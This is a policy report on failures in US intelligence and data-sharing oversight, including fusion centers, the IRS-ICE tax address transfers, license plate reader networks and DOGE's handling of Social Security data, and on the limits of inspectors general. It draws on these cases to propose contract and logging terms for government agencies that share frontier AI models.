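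In November 2014 GAO found that the centers' average score in DHS's annual assessment had risen by about 15 points in two years, to about 92 out of 100. The rise is weak evidence that centers had fixed the problems the Senate found. Centers filled in the assessment themselves, with DHS checking the answers, and the scores largely measured whether a center had policies and procedures in place. A center could score well by having a privacy policy on file, whether or not its analysts followed it. GAO also found that DHS still couldn't accurately account for the federal money going to the centers, a problem the Senate had reported two years earlier.

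Faults also recurred in DHS's own reporting. *A New Vision for Domestic Intelligence* (Reynolds and Patel, 2023) describes findings by Congress and the department's general counsel and inspector general, among others, that DHS intelligence officers had abused their counterterrorism powers against the racial justice protests after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. Another inspector general's report, from March 2022, found that 16 of the 21 DHS staff who collected intelligence from social media before the January 6 attack on the Capitol had less than a year of experience. Some said the criticism over the 2020 protests had made them reluctant to report threats.

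GAO's *Homeland Security* (August 2023) reported that the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis had not done some of the audits its own policies required, including one to check whether the people who accessed sensitive systems were authorized to. GAO recommended that the office first decide who was responsible for these audits, since apparently nobody had been assigned to do them.

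### Maine and Oregon

Problems inside a state's center often come to light because someone complains. George Loder, a Maine state trooper who had served on an FBI task force, sued his superiors in May 2020, alleging that the Maine Information and Analysis Center was illegally keeping information on gun buyers and people protesting a power line, and that the state police had punished him for objecting. The next month, an activist group published a huge collection of hacked police files known as BlueLeaks, including many of the center's documents. Outsiders could then read bulletins that had gone only to police and selected partners.

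The Maine House voted in 2021 to close the center, but the Senate did not agree, and the center stayed open. In December 2022 a federal jury awarded Loder $300,000 for retaliation, but it did not decide whether the center's files were legal. Maine lacked a good substitute for regular inspection, since the legislature seriously debated what the center kept only after an employee risked a career and hackers broke the law.

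In 2015, an investigator testing social media monitoring software at Oregon's fusion center searched for the hashtag #BlackLivesMatter. The search turned up posts by Erious Johnson, the civil rights director of the investigator's own agency, the state justice department. The investigator mistook the logo of the rap group Public Enemy for a threat to police and wrote a memo about it. The state's attorney general, Ellen Rosenblum, ordered a review.

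Rosenblum hired an outside lawyer, who could interview staff and read internal records. In a 2016 report, the lawyer blamed poor training, including on a state law that bars police from collecting information about people's political views unless it is linked to a crime. The law was already clear, but it didn't stop someone from running an obvious search with a new tool. Complaints about the center continued, and in 2021 opponents of a gas pipeline sued the state, alleging that the center had monitored their lawful protests.

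### The exposed library of 2023

DHS shares unclassified intelligence with the centers through the Homeland Security Information Network (HSIN). One section, HSIN-Intel, is open only to vetted intelligence staff from government agencies. On March 15, 2023, a DHS contractor accidentally opened it to every HSIN user.

In *Mitigation Measure for Preliminary Inquiry No. 2023-03*, Wainstein (2024) approved the department's response and attached the findings of its internal inquiry. The contractor, who did not know the network, changed the permissions to "everyone" while trying to fix a warning banner. The error lasted until May 11. The team that found it was measuring how customers used the site, not looking for security problems.

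During those eight weeks, unauthorized users viewed 439 of the intelligence office's products a total of 1,525 times. State and local users accounted for 524 of the views, private sector users for 518, federal users for 437 and people who weren't US citizens for 46. About 39% of the products were about cybersecurity. The damage was probably modest, because most of the government users could have gotten access if they had applied, and none of the unauthorized users could download or save anything.

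DHS's handling of the exposure is more worrying. The DHS Privacy Office rated the impact as minimal to low, but it hadn't reviewed any of the exposed products and believed that only the network's account holders had personal information at risk. The intelligence office's oversight officer noticed this in July and had two junior employees review all 439 products. They found 29 that contained information about US persons, including 13 that named individuals. One included a social media post with a police officer's home address and the birth dates and phone numbers of the officer's relatives.

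The reviewers also couldn't rely on the labels. They found 12 instances of a product naming an American without the proper marking for personal information. Many staff apparently thought that only sensitive details, such as Social Security numbers, counted as personal information.

The inquiry concluded in February 2024 that the exposure had violated the office's intelligence guidelines. It recommended only one measure, a message to staff explaining the differences between three categories of personal information, which Wainstein approved in May. The inquiry left the coding error to the technology team. It covered only the intelligence office's own products and didn't assess the effect on the many other agencies that share information through the network, according to a WIRED report quoted by Security Magazine. The public learned of the episode in September 2025, after the Brennan Center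 obtained the memo through a records request.

Hackers breached the same network in 2026. TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'* reports that staff twice dismissed the alarms as false positives. The hackers stole files of login credentials, and investigators had not determined whether they took anything else. The network holds no classified data, but TechRepublic's *DHS Confirms Breach of Homeland Security Information Network* says it may contain situation reports from police and emergency teams. The 2023 failure was of a different kind, but then too the people responsible decided there was little to worry about before they had checked.

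### Sharing a model across a task force

A written policy existed at nearly every stage, but usually nobody had both the duty to check compliance and the power to act on what they found. Center directors couldn't discipline federal staff, DHS couldn't routinely inspect state files, and agencies could vouch for records they had submitted themselves. DHS's annual assessment gave centers credit for having a policy. Centers kept receiving grants even when DHS couldn't say what the money had bought, so they had no financial reason to look for their own mistakes.

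No published audit appears to cover a fusion center's use of generative AI in 2025 or 2026. Centers could easily get it, though, because state and local governments can buy OpenAI's models through the federal purchasing office's discount offer. A state could buy a subscription for its center and give accounts to the city detectives and federal officers who work there. The contract would bind the state, but whether it also bound a DHS officer using a state account would depend on its terms, and few people would think to include terms for that case.

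A joint task force can avoid some of this. On the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces, local officers work on FBI cases, mostly on FBI systems and under FBI rules, so one agency is clearly in charge. But the FBI's rules may then override local ones. San Francisco suspended its participation in 2017 and Portland, Oregon, withdrew in 2019, partly because city officials couldn't be sure that their officers were following stricter local limits on investigating political activity. A task force that shares a model needs to decide in advance which rules apply to a prompt. The safest choice is to apply the strictest rule that binds the user, although it would be awkward if two people on the same case were allowed to ask different questions.

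If everyone uses a shared model through one platform, the platform can also log every prompt in the same way, regardless of who employs the user, and an administrator can suspend any account. Fusion centers never had these controls. The Senate's investigators had to work from drafts, emails and grant files, while an auditor of a shared model could start with a single log, provided that one agency owned it and the others had agreed to let the auditor read it.

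The 2023 error would be worse if an AI model had the same mistaken permissions. People opened the exposed products one at a time, about 27 times a day, and DHS could count the views because each was recorded. A model could read all 439 products in minutes and include the police officer's address in an answer to someone who had never opened the original. If the model relied on labels to decide what to withhold, it would fail to withhold private information in products that lacked privacy markings. Investigators could determine what had leaked only if the log listed every document the model opened.

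Part 23 already requires a center that runs its intelligence database on money from the crime-control law to get the funding agency's approval for "major modifications to system design." Connecting a language model to the database should count as a major modification. The agency could then refuse approval until a single named office had the log, the authority to suspend any user and a date for its first outside inspection. It could also make the next year's money depend on the result of that inspection.

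## How data-sharing agreements failed

Agencies whose staff don't work side by side, as they do in fusion centers, usually exchange information under a data-sharing agreement, which gives one agency access to some of another's files on written conditions. An agency that lets another use its frontier model, or passes on the model's answers, needs similar conditions. Tax, license plate and Social Security records have all reached people who shouldn't have had them despite such conditions, and enough is public to tell which conditions failed.

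### The parts of an agreement

In April 2025 the Treasury Department and DHS signed an agreement that let ICE ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for people's addresses. The government filed it in court with redactions, and a judge lifted nearly all of them a month later at the request of American Oversight, a watchdog group. The table draws on Treasury and DHS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and on the unsealed lines in American Oversight's *Here’s What the Government Tried to Keep Hidden* (2025).

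| Part | What it settles | The tax agreement's version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the recipient may do with the data | Investigate people for the crime of staying after a removal order, or for another specified federal crime |
| Permitted users | Who may see the data | ICE staff who need it for that work and have had training on the penalties for misuse |
| Onward sharing | Who else may receive it | Other people only as far as enforcing that criminal law requires, with a log of every later disclosure |
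| Security | How the recipient protects it | The IRS's standard security rules, and a report within 24 hours of any suspected leak |
| Audit right | How the owner checks | The IRS may inspect ICE's facilities, test its computers and interview its staff |
| Termination | When access ends and what happens to the data | No fixed end date; ICE destroys or returns the data under its own retention schedules |

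Most of the agreement's terms are strict. The log has to cover both the addresses and any "products made with/from" them. American Oversight complained that the agreement relies on internal compliance and self-reporting. This complaint understates the audit clause, which lets the IRS test ICE's systems itself, but the IRS is hardly an independent auditor because both agencies answer to the same president.

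ICE and IRS's *Implementing Agreement for the Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is weakest in how it handles addresses after ICE receives them. Under the agreement, ICE keeps the addresses in three of its own record systems, one of which holds the government's general files on immigrants. Officers use those files for ordinary deportation cases, which are civil matters outside the agreement's purpose. An officer who finds a new address in a file might not ask where it came from.

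### The tax addresses

Congress made tax records confidential in 1976, after the Nixon White House tried to use them against its enemies. One exception, section 6103(i)(2) of the tax code, lets the IRS give limited information to another agency for a non-tax criminal case. The head of that agency or its inspector general must ask in writing and give each taxpayer's name and address, the criminal statute involved and the specific reason the information is relevant. Only staff "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive the information, and they may use it only for that case.

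ICE asked the IRS for data three times, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025). In February 2025, before the agreement existed, ICE requested extensive records on about 700,000 people with deportation orders, including their relatives and Social Security numbers. The IRS refused. In mid-June, ICE requested data on its "full alien population" of more than 7 million people. An ICE official said the "primary goal" was to add recent addresses to ICE's data. The IRS refused again because the request lacked most of what the statute requires.

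On June 27, ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. The official who had directed the legal review of the June refusal told IRS staff to send nothing without approval. Treasury officials then told the IRS to get approval from someone else, who gave it the same day.

ICE named one employee as personally and directly engaged in all 1.28 million investigations. Reading each file once, at one minute per case, would have taken that employee more than ten years of full-time work. Government lawyers argued that an officer could be personally engaged in an investigation that begins with "a high-level view of agency data". That phrase might describe how a few large cases start, but the argument would let any agency satisfy the statute by naming its database manager.

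The IRS checked the requests with a computer script. TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS, found that the script accepted any address field containing a five- or nine-digit number, the length of a ZIP code. An entry such as "failed to provide" followed by 00001 passed. The script also rejected probable matches because it treated "AVE" and "AVE." as different streets.

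On August 7 the IRS gave ICE 47,289 records, about 3.7% of those ICE had requested. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains that a script matched 90.3% of them by name and taxpayer number, without comparing ICE's address with the one on file. In February 2026 the IRS admitted that some of ICE's addresses had been incomplete, and put the share at less than 5%, or fewer than about 2,400 people. This estimate covers only entries that looked defective, so it excludes addresses that were complete but wrong, which would also have passed.

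The security terms had failed before the IRS sent ICE any addresses. An IRS review in November 2023 found weaknesses in how ICE protected tax data it received through the Justice Department. ICE then missed three progress reports in a row, and the findings were still open when the IRS sent the addresses. In July 2025 ICE promised repairs without giving dates. It also told the IRS that it advised its staff not to receive tax information directly, although it had asked for more than a million addresses a month earlier. TIGTA reports that ICE still hadn't sent its January 2026 update by May, and that the IRS had to postpone its next site visit because a partial government shutdown had put the responsible ICE staff on leave. The audit right let the IRS find the weaknesses, but nothing in the process stopped it from signing a new agreement before they were fixed.

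The courts have treated the agreement and the practice differently. In February 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to block the agreement, holding that the statute allows the IRS to disclose an address in response to a valid request. It called the agreement "a nonbinding policy statement without legal effect". That helped the government, but it also means outsiders probably couldn't sue if the government breached the agreement's many safeguards. The agreement also gives third parties no rights, so the taxpayers whose information is in the files couldn't enforce it either.

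A challenge to the IRS's actual sharing of data succeeded because the statute's conditions bind the agency regardless of the agreement. On November 21, 2025, the district court barred the IRS from sharing more data unless it strictly follows the statute. A different panel of the appeals court upheld that order on September 8, 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review" (Raymond 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). DHS said it disagreed with the ruling. The IRS must also give advance notice of new disclosures, and it can file that notice under seal (FedScoop, *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*).

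On February 5, 2026, a federal court in Massachusetts barred ICE and DHS from viewing or acting on the addresses ICE already had. The government appealed, and at an October hearing the appeals judges suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. No decision in that appeal appears to be public.

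### License plate readers

The tax data went from one agency to another, whereas license plate networks connect thousands of agencies. Their cameras photograph passing cars and record the plate, time and place. Flock Safety, a leading vendor, lets each police department choose whether to share its records with individual departments, its whole state or a national pool. Departments in the pool can search one another's camera records.

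A police department that shares data through Flock can't easily tell whom its partners are working for. ICE could get Flock data without its own account by asking an officer who had one. In May 2025, 404 Media published an analysis of search logs from the police in Danville, Illinois. It found that over about a year, state and local officers around the country had run more than 4,000 searches either for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose.

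Illinois law forbids sharing license plate data with out-of-state police for immigration or abortion investigations. Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias began looking into compliance after a Texas sheriff's office searched cameras nationwide, including some in the Chicago suburb of Mount Prospect, for a woman who had had an abortion. Giannoulias's office counted 262 immigration-related searches of Mount Prospect's data in the first months of 2025. In August, it reported that an audit of 12 local departments had found that Flock let Customs and Border Protection access Illinois data under a pilot program. Flock said the pilot was meant to fight human trafficking and fentanyl, but its chief executive acknowledged that the company had communicated poorly and had not built separate permissions for federal users.

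An October 2025 study by the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights used public records to identify three ways that immigration authorities got data from police cameras. At least eight police agencies in the state had shared their cameras directly with the Border Patrol at some point that year. Of the three, only this route involved a decision by the agency that residents could hold it to. The Border Patrol also appeared to have had access to the data of at least ten departments that had not explicitly authorized it, and some local officers ran searches for immigration authorities, as in the Danville logs.

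Sometimes the log records the wrong person. According to press reports, a federal drug agent used the password of a detective in Palos Heights, Illinois, to run searches labeled as immigration violations. An auditor reading that log would have attributed the improper searches to the detective, who was a permitted user.

These failures were foreseeable. In February 2020 the California State Auditor published a review of license plate readers used by the Los Angeles and Fresno police and the Marin and Sacramento county sheriffs. The auditor's survey found that 230 of 391 police and sheriff's departments in the state used the readers. Los Angeles had stored about 320 million images, 99.9% of which showed vehicles that were not on a wanted list when they were photographed. Fresno and Marin each shared their images with hundreds of other organizations, and Sacramento shared its images with more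 than a thousand. There was no evidence that the three agencies had checked whether those organizations had a right and a need to see the images. State law had required a usage and privacy policy since 2016, but none of the four agencies had one that met all the law's requirements, and none had adequately audited its users' searches.

In 2025, after the Illinois findings, Flock cut off 47 out-of-state agencies from Illinois data and added a filter that blocks searches there if the stated reason mentions immigration or abortion. It paused the federal pilots, labeled federal users as such and removed them from the statewide and national pools, so each local department now has to agree individually to share with them. It also added a menu of offense types.

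The new permissions are the most useful change because they don't depend on anyone's honesty. The filter stops only careless users, since an officer searching as a favor to ICE can type "investigation" or pick a harmless item from the menu, as FBI staff did when the bureau let them choose a reason from a list. Permissions for federal users also don't affect searches that a local officer makes from a local account.

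### Social Security data

The third failure involved people inside the agency that owned the data. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, placed a team at the Social Security Administration. Team members on loan from elsewhere had signed agreements to follow the agency's rules and make no unauthorized disclosures. After unions sued, officials assured a federal court in Maryland that the team was looking for fraud and waste, had finished its privacy training and was working on closely monitored systems.

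On January 16, 2026, the Justice Department corrected those assurances in a notice to the court. Swift (2026), in *AFSCME v. SSA*, forwarded the notice to the appeals court for the unions. Among its disclosures:

- On March 3, 2025, a team member emailed DHS an encrypted file that the agency believes held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. The email was copied to a senior DOGE adviser and a DOGE-affiliated employee at the Labor Department. The agency hasn't been able to open the file and doesn't know whether either of them had the password.
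- From March 7 to 17, team members shared data through links on Cloudflare, an outside company's server that the agency had not approved. The agency can't tell what they put there or whether it is still there.
- On March 24 a team member sent a signed "Voter Data Agreement" to a political group that wanted to find voter fraud and overturn election results in some states. The agency has seen no evidence that the group received Social Security data.
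- That same morning, four days after the judge had restricted the team's access, a member was still searching personal records. The agency cut off access around noon.

The March 3 email is a small case of onward sharing. The agency had apparently approved the release of some data to DHS, so the main recipient may have been legitimate, but the notice describes no approval for the other two addresses on the email. The voter agreement is worse because one employee made a new data-sharing agreement in the agency's name without submitting it for agency review.

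The agency still considers its statement about network security accurate. The official had said that no private servers "have been integrated" with its systems, and sending data to an outside server by link may not count as integration. The statement's accuracy is little reassurance, because monitoring that looks for unauthorized devices won't necessarily notice an authorized person sending a file out of the network.

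The litigation has not produced a lasting limit on access. The full appeals court threw out the injunction on April 10, 2026, because the unions had not shown that they were likely to suffer serious harm without it, according to Law360's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal v. SSA* (2025). But the trial judge has allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence about whether DOGE ignored her orders, and has refused to reverse that decision, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*. Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Ron Wyden also demanded answers in July, according to FedScoop's *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’* (2026). In November, American Oversight sued for the agency's communications with DOGE, FedScoop's *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests* (2026) reports.

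DHS agents have since used Social Security data to search for voter fraud, as DOGE staff had done earlier. Knutson (2026) reports in *DOJ partially confirms DHS whistleblower allegations in new notice to federal court* that the Justice Department disclosed this in September, before the midterm elections.

### Who noticed, and when

| Failure | When it happened | Who found it | When the public learned |
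|---|---|---|---|
| IRS accepted defective addresses | August 2025 | Treasury's inspector general, who raised it about three months later | February 2026, from a court filing |
| Police searched plate data for immigration purposes | The year to May 2025 | Reporters and researchers using public records | May 2025 |
| California police shared plate data without checking recipients | Unclear, under rules dating from 2016 | The state auditor | February 2020 |
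| DOGE staff put Social Security data on Cloudflare | March 2025 | The agency's own review, at least six months later | January 2026, from a court filing |
| A DOGE team member sent off the signed voter agreement | March 2025 | A separate agency review, about eight months later | January 2026, from the same filing |

The tax and Social Security failures took six to ten months to become public. These are only the cases we know about, so the typical delay could be much longer.

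Lawsuits mattered because they made officials describe the data access under oath, and government lawyers had to correct the record when those descriptions turned out to be wrong. The plaintiffs did not discover the misuse, but without the Maryland case, the Social Security Administration might have dealt with the Cloudflare links privately. A contract could create a similar duty by requiring a senior official to certify every few months who has had access, and to correct any false certification promptly.

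The license plate failures became public for a different reason. Local police are subject to state public records laws, and Danville's logs listed other departments' searches of its cameras as well as its own, so one town's records exposed a national practice. An intelligence agency's model logs will never be available this way, but the owner of shared data can still insist on its own record of every search that uses the data.

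Whistleblowers can report problems sooner than auditors, but their claims are more open to dispute. In August 2025 Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, alleged that DOGE staff had copied a database covering nearly every American into a poorly secured cloud environment. The agency said it knew of no compromise. The January 2026 notice doesn't mention the alleged copy.

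### Sharing a model and its answers

The license plate searches are the closest guide to what will happen with frontier models, because an officer with access can do a favor in a minute. Suppose ICE's contract forbids profiling protesters, but a city police department has its own subscription without that ban. An ICE officer sends a detective a list of names and asks for a summary of each person's politics. The model's log shows a permitted user on a permitted account, and nobody has breached the company's contract with ICE.

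The contract should treat a request made for another agency as use by that agency, so that both agencies' limits apply. It should require users to record the case and who made the request, and it should forbid shared passwords. The tax code's phrase "personally and directly engaged" is a useful model, since the district court read it to exclude someone who merely relays information. The contract could include a written exception for genuine joint investigations. A dishonest detective could still do ICE a casual favor, but would have to falsify the record by leaving out its name.

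Software makes the same problem larger. If one agency connects another agency's system to its model with a single access key, thousands of people may appear in the log as one user, much as one ICE employee was named for 1.28 million cases. Each request should therefore identify the person who started it, and the contract should let the company or the agency that owns the account refuse requests without that information.

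A model's output is harder to trace than the data it draws on. An address copied from a tax file can be matched to that file. But a model might combine a tax record, a police report and a purchased data set to write that someone "probably lives with a brother on the east side", and nothing in that sentence would show where the information came from. If an officer pastes it into an email, the recipient can't know that the tax code restricts its use.

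The tax agreement is the right starting point because it treats any copy or transcription as a new record that ICE must label and account for. A contract for a model should extend this rule to the model's answers, so that each answer is subject to the conditions on its most restricted source. If the agency's log already records each answer's sources and recipients, the system only has to mark the answer with its log entry number. Anyone can remove the number by retyping the text, so the mark can't replace the log. The system should also have to obtain the recipient's written agreement before sending restricted output outside the agency, which would have caught the two extra names on the March 3 email.

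Termination is a bigger problem if an agency customizes a model by training it further on its files. The model may then be able to repeat passages from those files or reveal facts in them, and deleting the files doesn't remove what it has learned. Researchers have methods for making a model forget particular records, but none is reliable enough to prove that a specific detail, such as an address, is gone. The agency therefore can't keep a promise to "destroy or return" the data without also destroying the model.

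The easiest solution is to keep restricted records out of training and store them in a separate database that the model can search. The owner can then cut off access in an afternoon. If an agency has a good reason to train on the records, the contract should require the owner's consent beforehand, a list of every file used, and deletion of the customized model when the data agreement ends. Until then, the contract should treat the model as a copy of the data, so that the agency can't lend the model to anyone who isn't allowed to see the files.

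The tax agreement mentions AI only to require that ICE disclose any use of AI with tax data to the IRS office that checks security. That office then assesses whether the use meets its safeguards. The clause doesn't require the office to approve the use first, and ICE has a record of missing reports, so it could also disclose AI use late.

Platform partners bring in companies that never signed the original terms. A request may pass through a contractor's software, a cloud provider's servers and a developer's model, and each company may keep a copy. The Cloudflare links involved only one outside company, and the Social Security Administration still couldn't find out what that company's server held.

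The tax agreement also requires ICE to put the IRS's confidentiality and security requirements into its contracts with contractors and subcontractors, inspect each contractor and certify its compliance to the IRS. A contract for a model should borrow this approach. It should name every company that handles prompts or answers, require each to accept the same limits on use as well as on security, and bar adding others without notice. It should also require these companies to keep logs and answer an auditor's questions directly, so that the auditor doesn't have to go through the partner.

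Repeating the developer's limits in each contract doesn't settle who can enforce them. If the developer isn't a party to the contract between the partner and the agency, it may have no right to object when the agency breaks the limits. That contract could name the developer as a third-party beneficiary, an outsider who may enforce a promise made for its benefit. The partner might resist giving its supplier a way to sue its customer.

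## Inspectors general and other outside reviewers

Even a company with the right to enforce its limits needs evidence that an agency has broken them, and usually only the agency holds the records containing that evidence. Inspectors general have a legal right to read those records, and, with some exceptions, an agency's head may not stop them from opening or finishing an inquiry.

### What an inspector general can do

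The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives the Defense Department's inspector general access to the department's records, including classified ones. If the inspector general heard that a military office had used a model to profile protesters, investigators could read the model's logs and the parts of the contract that the public can't see. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a memo to Pentagon officials, cites the act as authority for access to whatever people and materials the office decides it needs.

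The investigators would probably also want records from the AI company or its platform partner. An inspector general can subpoena documents from anyone outside the federal government and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The Justice Department's inspector general got the phone companies' copies of the FBI's exigent letters this way. The Pentagon's inspector general, unlike most, can also compel testimony from outsiders, so an OpenAI engineer stationed at a military command might have to answer questions under oath.

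Inspectors general must post their final reports online, apart from classified and other protected material. If they find a particularly serious problem, they can report it to the agency's head, who must send the report to Congress within seven days. They must also tell the attorney general when they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a federal crime. Breaking a contract's limit on surveillance isn't usually a crime, so this duty would matter mainly if the agency's use of the model had also broken a surveillance law.

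### Where those powers stop

An inspector general can recommend that the Pentagon suspend an analyst's account or stop using a model for some purpose, but can't order either. GAO, Congress's auditor, can also only make recommendations. It recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, and the department partly agreed. The Pentagon sent a corrective plan in August 2024 but, according to GAO, had provided nothing further by September 2025.

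The Inspector General Act also lets the defense secretary stop an inquiry before it produces a recommendation. The secretary can prohibit an audit, investigation or subpoena that needs access to intelligence matters, sensitive operational plans or certain other secrets, if the secretary decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days, and the secretary must explain the decision. The attorney general and the homeland security secretary have similar powers. Most of the disputed uses of frontier models involve intelligence or military operations, so the exception covers the cases that most need outside review. The duty to notify Congress makes the power politically risky to use, but it does not restart the inquiry.

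A finished inquiry can remain secret. The Pentagon inspector general's list of *Evaluations* includes a January 2026 report that has no redacted version, and the list directs readers to file a Freedom of Information Act request. The office's February 2026 evaluation of Maven, a military AI program that finds objects in images and video, is also classified. Members of Congress with the right clearances can read such reports, but an AI company whose contract is at issue probably can't.

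The shortage of technical staff may be the easiest limit to fix, though it is serious now. Inspectors general mostly employ auditors, lawyers and criminal investigators. They also need people who can tell whether a model's logs are complete, trace an agent's searches through several databases and test a classifier. AI companies pay such people much more than the government does. Without them, an inspector general may have to accept the agency's own explanation of how a system works. Even with better access powers, reviewers could have found the FBI's unlogged filter only if they knew that such a feature could exist.

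### Independence since January 2025

On January 24, 2025, President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons before removing an inspector general, and Trump gave neither. Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the firings were illegal but refused to reinstate the plaintiffs, partly because the president could give proper notice and fire them again a month later.

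The ruling makes the notice requirement a weak protection. The requirement gives Congress a month to object to a removal, but the courts may not undo a removal that ignores it. An inspector general who could be fired without notice has a reason to avoid the subjects that would most annoy the White House, and outsiders can't tell how many inquiries were never opened as a result. In fall 2025, the White House budget office also withheld money from the council that runs websites for many inspectors general, and several of the sites went offline. The White House later released some of the funding.

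The offices still criticize agencies, however. The Veterans Affairs Department's inspector general was among those Trump fired, but the office has since published a critical review of the department's chatbots. Treasury's tax inspectorate exposed the defective checks on ICE's requests for addresses. The firings probably do the most damage where a sensitive inquiry will happen only if the inspector general personally insists on it.

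Internal civil rights staff have less protection. The Department of Homeland Security's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties had about 150 employees when the department began dismissing most of them in March 2025. A department spokesperson said the office had obstructed immigration enforcement. The office investigated complaints and advised on new programs, so it could question a tool before there was any misuse for an inspector general to investigate. After advocacy groups sued, the department said it would continue the office's legally required work. But the law sets no minimum staffing level, and a few employees can't review the department's many AI tools in depth.

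The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. It can see classified records and held a public forum on AI in national security in July 2024. In January 2025 the administration removed all three of the board's Democratic members (Hendrix, 2025, *Watching the Watchers*). That left one member, and the board needs three to conduct oversight (Nextgov, 2025, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*).

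Two of the three sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that Trump had removed them illegally. Walton wrote that unlimited power to fire members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling on July 1 (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). It then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

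According to Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026), *Slaughter* ended removal protections for independent agencies. That makes the former members' case much harder. On November 13, James (2026) was still urging the appeals court to side with them in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. Even if they win, the board might not be revived. Under the order of the U.S. District Court (2025), one plaintiff could serve no later than January 29, 2026, so reinstating the other would not by itself give the board three members.

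GAO's independence is better protected, because its head serves a single 15-year term and only Congress can remove them. But the president nominates the head, and the last one's term ended in December 2025. In November 2026, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee considered Eric Ueland, who had joined Trump's White House budget office in 2025, at its *Nominations* (2026) hearing. If the Senate confirms him, he will shape GAO's audits for several administrations.

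### What reviewers have examined so far

No inspector general or GAO review published in 2025 or 2026 appears to examine whether an agency kept to the limits in a frontier AI contract. The closest reviews assess whether agencies manage AI well and have good policies for it.

GAO's largest recent review of military AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026), examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's program for making its AI safe and lawful. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office in charge had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganized. A council meant to coordinate the program did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).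 Of the program's 64 planned lines of work, 29 were still unfinished in April 2026.

GAO also found that the department's guidelines for responsible AI aren't always followed (Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). It surveyed 10 parts of the department, including the Army, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026)). The Marine Corps said it couldn't get the program's tools on classified networks, and the Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models were opaque.

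The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, since the Pentagon had counted 378 AI uses by February and thought the true number was higher. The survey is also old. GAO began its audit in September 2024, collected the answers between June and August 2025, and published them 14 months later. The Pentagon signed its first large contracts with the four AI companies during the survey, and its dispute with Anthropic began and reached the courts before GAO had finished. Audits that take two years can help improve later rules, but they will rarely catch misuse soon enough to matter.

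According to GAO, the Pentagon's January strategy makes freedom from companies' usage restrictions part of its definition of Responsible AI. An auditor who measures the department against that definition could therefore treat the removal of a company's limit as progress. To check whether the department is following a contract limit, the auditor would have to use the contract as the standard.

In June 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general began checking the status of open recommendations from five earlier reviews, two of them on quantum technology. One of the five, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (November 2024), found that the department's AI office was late in producing planned AI guidance. The follow-up will include the classified Maven report, so it may reach operational systems. But its stated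 aim is to learn whether the department did what earlier reports advised, and no earlier report is known to have advised on limits in frontier model contracts.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and two other agencies were not collecting lessons from their AI purchases, including which contract terms had worked. A 2026 letter from Senator Warren's office cites reports that the NSA conducted a classified review of xAI's model Grok before the Pentagon allowed it onto classified systems.

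The Veterans Affairs review shows that an inspector general can examine generative AI fairly quickly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the office studied chat tools that hospital staff were already using. FedScoop reported its finding that the department had supplied the tools without proper oversight and had little ability to monitor errors. A similar team with security clearances could study GenAI.mil in about the same time. The DoD Office of Inspector General doesn't need a crime or a supplier's complaint to begin, and it accepts requests from Congress. Senators asked it in October 2025 to evaluate domestic troop deployments, and it opened that evaluation in May 2026.

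### What Congress can demand

Congress can require reports, hold closed hearings, subpoena contracts and refuse to pay for a program. By law, intelligence agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities and promptly report illegal ones. The duty to report illegal activities doesn't cover a use that breaks a company's limit but no law, and an agency could decide that the committees didn't need to hear about it.

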